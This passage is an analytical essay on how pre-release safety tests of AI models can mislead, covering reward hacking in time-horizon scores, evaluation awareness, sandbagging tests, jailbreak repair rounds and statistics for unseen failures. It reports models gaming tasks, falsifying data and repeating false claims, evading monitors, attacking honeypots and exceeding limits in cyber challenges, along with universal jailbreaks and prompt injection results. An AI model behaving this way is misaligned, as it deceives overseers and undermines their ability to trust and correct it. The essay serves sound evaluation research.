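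Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, because a half-hearted attack makes the safeguards look strong. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied it automatically, including in long agent jobs. A test with simple hand-written prompts would have shown only how well the safeguards resisted such prompts. Conversely, OpenAI warns that testers with far more resources than any real attacker could exaggerate the danger.

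OpenAI does not always describe its own scores this carefully. In its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". But a better harness or a larger budget could still raise the score. Under the playbook OpenAI published in May, the result is an upper bound only if further elicitation has stopped helping.

More time helps, but testers can run out of suitable tasks before they run out of time. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, it used a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set the bound without first writing more hard tasks.

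METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. These are reasonable grounds for an opinion, but they do not measure the limit of what the model can do. METR thought a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

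When tests do not establish the limit of what a model can do, companies sometimes act as if it has a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### Successes that weren't real

Agents sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for example by finding a file that contains the answer. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can substantially change a test's main result.

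METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a horizon of six hours may finish such a task in much less than six hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve has roughly the form

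P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>β</sup>]

where *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *H* is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* = *H*, the probability is one half.

METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. When these no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. If β were 1, the correction would reduce the predicted success rate on a 13-hour task from 50% to 32%.

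eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The scoring rule changed the result about 24-fold, compared with twofold for GPT-5.4. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure is not a usable measurement. The lower figure may understate the model's ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

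When a test measures a dangerous ability, false successes are less worrying than false failures, because they make the model look more capable than it is and its developer more cautious. But false successes are dangerous in a test of good behaviour. If an agent falsely reports that it checked its work, and the marker reads only the report, the marker will record the agent as honest.

Other faults can distort a score in either direction. If the questions or answers were in the training data, the model may score well from memory. If it refuses some tasks, its score will be too low. Some tasks are broken, with a missing file or a wrong answer key, and OpenAI considers such tasks common enough to be a standard risk.

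A few more days would probably help most in judging the tasks a test already covers. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR's software breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check that the model had enough tokens. METR then uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which ones to re-score. An evaluator with three days could have a score for GPT-5.4 without yet knowing whether the right figure was 13 hours or 6. Extra time won't make estimates beyond 16 hours reliable, though, until someone writes longer tasks.

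### When a model recognises the test

Testers also have to consider evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. This is harder to correct for than cheating, because the transcript may show exactly the behaviour the testers hoped to see.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But Apollo also found that in 52% of the relevant samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. The figure was 0% in the comparison condition.

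That contrast suggests that the motive for underperforming also revealed that the task was a test. If so, the problem is hard to fix, because Apollo has to supply a motive to find out whether a model would act on it, and such motives are rare in ordinary work.

Apollo later tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20,000 further runs, where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing. When questioned after a falsification, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or held back a correction.

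These samples are large by the standards of most safety tests. The 95% interval for 17 failures in 10,000 runs is about 0.10% to 0.27%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment. It cited the high rates of awareness and the short testing period. Testing lasted three days, with high-throughput access and visible reasoning for two of them.

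| Model | Apollo's test | Samples showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Sandbagging, with a motive to underperform | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sandbagging, comparison condition | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Comparison with Astra, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

The table gives three quite different figures for GPT-5.5, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Only figures from the same test at the same effort are comparable, and on that basis Astra shows more awareness than GPT-5.5. The rise may not have been steady, since Forkast, a news site, reports 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between the two models. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the Astra card, where OpenAI says Apollo had no access to Sol's written reasoning.

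OpenAI reported in its GPT-6.2 card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. This may be right, but two equally well-behaved models would also get similar scores. Mowshowitz also predicts that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always be aware of being tested, which goes further than the evidence supports.

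### Is the good behaviour real?

When Astra came out, the newsletter Transformer wrote that it was hard to know whether the model was safe or had just detected that it was being graded. Either could explain a low rate of misbehaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Those runs then provide no information about real use, and only the others count. If the model recognises the test in a share *a* of *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the rest is about

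3 / [*n*(1 − *a*)]

For the ten-day test of 3,000 trials, a share of 41.1% raises the bound from 0.1% to only 0.17%. If the true share were 99%, just 30 runs would count and the bound would be about 10%. So the awareness that Apollo can see in the reasoning does fairly little damage to the statistics, and the serious worry is recognition that the model doesn't write down. (The remaining runs may also come from the least suspicious scenarios, which are probably the mildest.)

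There are reasons to worry that Astra could recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI also found that, when instructed to underperform, Astra could evade monitors designed to catch this. These results don't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, but they make a transcript with no warning signs less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

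Some evidence supports the more favourable reading. In the replayed coding jobs, Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol even when neither model mentioned being evaluated. The gap was wider in the honeypot test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. At maximum reasoning effort and without cyber safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. When reasoning about the test, Astra mostly considered whether the task was meant to be impossible, while Sol also considered how the honeypot was built, so recognising a trap evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it.

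OpenAI has been fairly careful in interpreting this result. Six days after publishing the card, it added a warning that finding no failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during a test, the test should be treated like one whose questions were in the training data. To look for the most troubling cases, OpenAI has another model read the reasoning behind good behaviour and judge whether thoughts about oversight came first. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgment is an interpretation of the text and doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

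A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results hard to interpret. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed the simulation.

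AISI notes that the result is much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to excuse its behaviour. AISI was running follow-up experiments to measure how much this belief affects what Astra does.

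The evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol seems good, at least on tasks like these, but the evidence for any particular rate of misbehaviour in real use is much weaker. More runs of the same scenarios would not change that, as Apollo's 10,000 runs show. More time would help if evaluators used it to build more realistic tests, or to vary the clues that a scenario is a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Greater realism seems possible, since models rarely label replays of real ChatGPT conversations as tests.

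### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems matter when a company uses its evidence to state an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for models including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

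Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment of an unknown, pervasive kind is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. The limitations it lists include that the models' covert abilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

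In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

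If Anthropic's methods would not detect a higher risk, its report is weak evidence that the risk is low. METR's agreement then depends mostly on what it believes about the models' abilities. Those beliefs come partly from tests that set only a lower limit on what a model can do, and METR's own quick test of Mythos 5 had failed to find an upper limit. The argument that risk is low because abilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas good evidence of alignment might not.

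Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, the models scored so close to the top on Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability that the tests could not measure much further progress.

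## What an already-fixed failure report shows

Before release, developers repair many of the failures that testers find. The system card may then mention a fixed failure report, which records a failure that testers found and the developer says it has repaired. Some readers find this reassuring because the problem is gone, while others take it as a warning because the model still had the problem shortly before release. Either reaction can be reasonable, because a repair might support any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

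### Four claims about one repair

Suppose a tester asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the user's photographs. The developer retrains the agent and says the problem is fixed.

The developer may mean only that the agent no longer deletes the photographs when it gets the same request in the same folder. A retest can show this, but one run is rarely enough. If the agent originally deleted the photographs 30% of the time, an unrepaired agent would pass a single retest 70% of the time. It takes nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The testers also have to use the version that customers will get.

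A broader claim is that the developer has repaired the whole class of failure, such as deleting anything the user would want to keep. Checking this requires new variants that nobody used in making the repair, with different files and different reasons for tidying up. The limits of a class are also hard to define. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models. It points out that one failure can arise through several mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not transfer to another. The coding agent might delete photographs because it thinks they are worthless or because it has misread which folder it is in, and teaching it to value photographs would not prevent the second mistake.

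To also show that the agent is now safer overall, testers need a fresh sample of tasks, drawn in the same way for the old and new versions, and the new version must fail less often. The sample should include tasks unrelated to the repair, in case the repair made the agent fail more often on those. Detecting a small improvement can take more prompts than the whole ten-day test.

The fix for a reported failure is almost no evidence that the agent is safe on untested tasks. That claim needs a separate argument that the untested tasks resemble the tested ones in whatever makes the agent fail.

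### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a repair that OpenAI made during outside testing. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. In a test of requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders, an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release checkpoints, including GPT-6 Astra's, had refused all of them.

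SecureBio received updated configurations on November 6. With the filters still off, an updated variant refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

A rise from 2.1% to 100% on the same test is far too large to be luck, so it is good evidence that the specific failure was fixed. It is weaker evidence that similar failures were fixed, because a model would score 100% whether it had learned to avoid the underlying harm or only to recognise this sort of request. Testers could distinguish the two only by trying new variants.

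Ordinary customers probably would not have seen the failure in this form, because the variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, since attackers might get past the filters and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users.

In some cases, the early variant swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that such help could still transfer to harmful inputs. A grader who checked only for dangerous material in the answer might have recorded a pass both before and after the repair.

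This case also shows why testers repeat old tests on new models, a practice called regression testing. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse requests that GPT-6 Astra had refused.

### AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The evidence is weaker for the universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, expert red-teamers took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI says this final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. The card reports those campaigns separately from AISI's work, so this result does not show that the final configuration blocks the jailbreak AISI found, and there is no outside confirmation that it does.

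AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of finding and fixing jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes its general process as reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and retesting. According to the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to launch. AISI often developed them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

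If OpenAI's repairs had covered most of the class, AISI should eventually have had a round where it found nothing. It never did, which is fairly strong evidence that the repairs were narrow, at least against attackers with AISI's advantages. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and could see in real time how the filters labelled its messages. Real attackers can't do this and would presumably need longer.

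OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The best attack from this search succeeded on 10% of tasks in the initial campaign and on none when retested after further mitigations. Because the retest covered only that attack, it doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist others. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

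An earlier project better supports the claim that repairs can make a system safer overall. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI strengthened them and AISI attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

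This evidence shows how hard it is to find the next failure, which is more informative than whether the old ones still work. Figures for the hours AISI spent in each round would strengthen it. AISI's growing familiarity with the system should have made attacks easier, so the increase in difficulty was probably not caused by the testers.

Ordinary software faults are easier to fix permanently than faults in a language model. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with an attack on the AI model and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Engineers can inspect a changed line of code and work out which inputs it affects, but they can't yet do this with a model's changed weights, so they have to find out by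 testing.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has seen

A list of repaired failures also contains information about the failures still missing from it. The standard way to extract that information is Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method came from his wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

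Suppose 1,000 trials show 12 types of failure, six of which appear only once. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of trials, the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new type is

*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n* = 6 / 1,000 = 0.6%

This is because any one of the 1,000 trials, had it come last, would have produced a new type of failure only if that type appeared nowhere else in the record. That is true of six trials.

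The mathematics is short. Let *p*<sub>*j*</sub> be the chance that a trial shows failure type *j*. For type *j* to make its first appearance right after *n* trials, it has to be absent from all *n* and then turn up, so the expected chance of a new type is

Σ *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

In *n* + 1 trials, the expected number of types seen exactly once is (*n* + 1) times the same sum. Dividing the number seen once by *n* + 1 therefore gives an estimate of the chance of a new type that is exact on average, as *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting, sets out. With 1,000 trials, dividing by *n* instead makes little difference.

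Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 trials failed, a rate of 4%, and that the developer repairs all 12 types of failure perfectly. The failure rate should fall to about 0.6%. The repairs don't reduce this remaining 0.6%, because it consists of types that nobody has seen. If people used the model ten million times a day on tasks like those in the test, they would meet about 60,000 of these failures each day.

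How often each type of failure appeared matters more than the length of the list. If all 12 types had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, and the testers would have some reason to think they had found most of the failures this kind of test can find. System cards would be more useful if they included these counts along with the repairs.

### What the 0.6% assumes

The estimate is imprecise when it rests on six observations. Treating six as an ordinary small count gives a rough 95% range of 0.2% to 1.3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

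1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / *n*)

For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points, which is useless for a figure of 0.6%.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from a single pool, and the estimate applies to the next draw from that pool, not to real use. Red-teamers break this assumption whenever they follow up a promising attack, as do prompts written from templates. If one template has 25 variants, a rare failure may show up 25 times or not at all, so few failure types appear exactly once and the estimate comes out too low.

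The result also depends on what counts as a type. If testers merge the 12 types into four broad ones, each seen several times, the estimate drops from 0.6% to zero although the model is the same. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show a similar effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They split 14 activities into 78 states by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. As the divisions became finer, more of real use fell into states with little data. At the finest division they tried, about 95% of it was in states with fewer than five examples. They note that a coarse grouping gives only a lower limit on the gaps.

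Two fixed failures belong to the same type if one repair removes both. Testers can only guess whether two failures share a type until they have tried the repair on new variants.

Good–Turing estimation relies on observed failures, so after a clean run, counting failure types gives an estimate of zero, and the rule of three is a safer guide. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software by counting every kind of program behaviour, harmless or not, the way an ecologist counts species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it produces any new behaviour. This holds only if an error would be counted as a new kind of behaviour. Someone evaluating an AI agent would therefore need to sort its actions finely enough to distinguish deleting a useless file from deleting a precious one.

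Finally, the 0.6% figure is based on the assumption that repairs affect only the listed types. The true figure would be lower if the repairs also removed some unseen failures, and higher if they created new ones.

### Does a repair earn credit?

Software engineers disagree about what should happen to a test record after a repair. Those who use reliability growth models give credit for it. The simplest such model assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that every repair removes one fault and adds none. After *k* repairs the failure rate is then

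φ(*N* − *k*)

Engineers estimate *N* and φ from the gaps between failures, which should lengthen as faults are removed. If they estimate that there were 20 equally common faults, 12 repairs would have removed 60% of the failure rate. In practice, some faults are more common than others, and testers tend to find those first, so early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones.

Treating a repaired program as a new one with no record sounds cautious, but it can be more lenient than keeping the old record because it discards the failure along with the successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

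In the ten-day test, a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean trials. Suppose the model fails on trial 300 and the developer repairs it. An evaluator who starts again needs 3,000 more clean trials. An evaluator who keeps the failure on the record has a 95% bound of about 4.74/*n*, and so needs about 4,740 trials in total, or about 4,440 more. If the failure comes on trial 2,500, keeping the record requires only about 2,240 more, so starting again is stricter. A cautious evaluator could use the larger of the two figures.

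The same 2025 paper shows how much a worst-case analysis depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. If the assessor has stated those beliefs only very coarsely, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future correct operation to zero, however many successes were recorded.

A middle position is to keep counting evidence from before a change if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on such arguments for self-driving cars, whose software changes constantly. The earlier record helps most when there is little data from after the change, as is usual just before an AI release.

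How plausible the assumption is for a language model depends on the kind of repair. A filter that can only block answers may block harmless ones, but it won't make a chatbot give harmful answers it used to withhold, so the old test record for harmful answers should still apply. An agent, however, may look for a way around the block. In one test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a monitor's refusal in 5% of runs. There is even less reason to rely on the old record after retraining, which changes weights that the model uses for every task.

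### Whether repairs cover new variants

Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports results for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and for a newer set of stronger attacks in largely the same format. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted.

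| Model | Known connector attacks | Stronger attacks, similar format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the known attacks fell by a factor of 12, from 35.1% to 2.9%, but on the stronger attacks it fell by only a quarter. Some of the improvement carried over, but a reader who saw GPT-5.4's score of 99.8% would not have guessed that nearly a third of the stronger attacks still worked.

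OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. When OpenAI tested resistance to hidden instructions written by GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly 18-fold. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, roughly threefold. The two tests measure success differently, so these reductions are only loosely comparable, but the training seems to have helped against outsiders' attacks, though probably less than against GPT-Red's.

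OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra deal with the problem of familiarity more directly. An attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data wrote half of the prompts. Astra refused 98.2% of the requests in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also ran a fairer test, with attackers that could adapt to Astra and were quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than its predecessors against these too.

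In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised regression tests of all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and a new wave of red teaming. In tests of the model with its safeguards, neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them still produced working exploits on the benchmark. But new searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for those too. The fixes therefore worked against close variations on the known attacks, but not against every new method.

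OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites testing and remediation as evidence that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results against unfamiliar attackers support that comparison, but the remediation shows only that OpenAI acted on the failures it found.

Tests run after the Hugging Face break-in show a similar partial success with a model's own behaviour. Astra did not misbehave in the honeypot test. OpenAI says it did not create honeypot exercises for training but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, which suggests that the effect of this training carried over. OpenAI built two more tests after Astra's training. In one, Astra never tried to get around a monitor that had blocked its action. In the other, where the obstacle was a warning or an access error, it looked for another way through in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These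 were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards. Astra also sometimes broke its limits in AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had fixed the behaviour in the honeypot test while related behaviour persisted elsewhere.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code realigned a model that had become broadly misaligned. It makes sense that narrow training can reverse bad behaviour if it can also spread it.

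Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair GPT-4o by training it on good conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test, but with an instruction resembling the original coding data, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The researchers replicated the result with DeepSeek-V3.1. A developer who had rerun only the standard test would have reported the problem as fixed.

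A claim about a whole class of failures depends heavily on which variants are tested. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of Anthropic's automated researchers, describes three kinds of unfamiliar test: new scenarios from the same benchmark, a different dataset, and a different format, such as agent work instead of chat. It also describes an open-ended audit in which another model invented scenarios. All of these deliberately targeted the mechanism that the repair was meant to address. Passing them is good evidence that the repair generalises within that mechanism, but it doesn't show that the same failure can't arise in another way.

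### Repairs that cause new failures

Fine-tuning a model on well-behaved examples can make it more misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments with four models and three pairs of training and test sets. In every case, this fine-tuning increased misalignment on the matching test. The increase was mostly limited to the subject of the training, with privacy in the Llama models as the main exception. The new failures appeared close to the area that the training should have improved, so a retest using the original examples could easily miss them.

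Developers also have to balance needless refusals against unsafe answers. GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless requests in one of OpenAI's biology tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1%. Over the same period, unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Someone who had complained about needless refusals would consider the problem successfully fixed, even if people worried about misuse thought the model had become slightly worse.

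Old tests also become less useful as developers fix the faults those tests find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after insects that become resistant to a poison farmers keep using. OpenAI has retired both prompt injection tests in the table because recent models score close to the maximum. Such tests can still catch an old fault that returns, as SecureBio's did, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a model has no new faults.

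Evaluators can give the developer some examples of a failure and keep others back for the retest, so that the developer can't tune the repair to the examples used to test it. But this leaves the developer with less to work with, and that drawback outweighs the benefit if the failure is dangerous and attackers are likely to find it soon.

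## How to weigh task categories that were never tested

After testing a system and fixing the problems found, a developer still has to decide what to do about the kinds of task nobody tested. The developer could ignore them, which assumes they are safe, or refuse to release the system until testers have covered every kind of task, which demands a guarantee. Any position in between requires a way to compare the risk from untested tasks with the risks that testers measured.

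### Listing the gaps

Testers can start by listing the categories of task people are likely to give the model. For each one, they estimate how much use it will get and how bad a failure could be, then write down how many trials they ran. The table shows these figures for an imaginary office agent after the ten-day test of 3,000 trials. The severity figures are relative, with a failure in making payments rated 50 times as bad as a wrong answer to a question.

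| Task category | Share of use | Severity of a failure | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 60% | 1 | 1,800 |
| Writing code | 30% | 2 | 900 |
| Managing files | 8% | 10 | 297 |
| Making payments | 1.9% | 50 | 3 |
| Changing who can log in to company systems | 0.1% | 100 | 0 |

A system card could accurately report 3,000 clean trials without telling readers that only three involved payments. With three clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for payment tasks is 63%.

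Pal and colleagues propose a single number for such gaps, which they call blind-spot mass. It is the share of use that falls in categories with fewer than τ examples:

*B*(τ) = Σ *P*(*x*) · 1{*N*(*x*) < τ}

Here *P*(*x*) is a category's share of use, *N*(*x*) is the number of examples in it, and the last factor is 1 if there are too few examples and 0 otherwise. The version for unequal risks also weights each term by the consequences of failure. Suppose the testers of the office agent want at least 30 trials per category, enough to put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate if no trial fails. The blind-spot mass is then 2%, but if each category's use is multiplied by its severity, payments and login changes make up 34% of the total.

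Untested tasks can also account for most of the failures even if they are a small share of all tasks. If the agent failed on 0.1% of tasks in the well-tested categories and 10% of tasks in the other two, those two would produce two-thirds of its failures.

Pal and colleagues' results are less useful than their definition. With a threshold of five examples, 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis gave a blind-spot figure of about 95%, the same as their motion-sensor data. They seem to read too much into this match when they take it as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. At most 55 diagnoses could have had five examples among 275 admissions, so a detailed list of diagnoses was bound to look thinly covered. The motion-sensor figure also depended on how finely they divided the data. A blind-spot figure for an AI model would mean little unless the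 evaluators published their list of categories with it, and preferably fixed the list before testing.

### What public benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps of this kind in widely used benchmarks. They read the public documentation of five large developers, picked five of the benchmarks these companies used, and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then matched the labels to the four risks named in the code, and some questions count towards more than one.

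| Risk named in the code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

For loss of control, the last column counts questions about evading human oversight. There were also no questions about whether a model could copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

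The 88.2% figure greatly overstates how well manipulation is covered, because Prandi and colleagues counted questions about false statements and social bias as coverage of manipulation. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of the 844 questions, 813 are labelled as conflict with human intentions, and most of those are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

On the other hand, the choice of benchmarks explains much of the imbalance. One general-knowledge exam supplies 59% of the questions, and nobody would expect it to cover breaking into networks. Prandi and colleagues left out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They also did not analyse a SecureBio test that appears in their list of tests used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their study is good evidence that the public benchmarks companies cited most in 2025 had little to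 do with the gravest risks, but it is not good evidence that nobody was testing for those risks.

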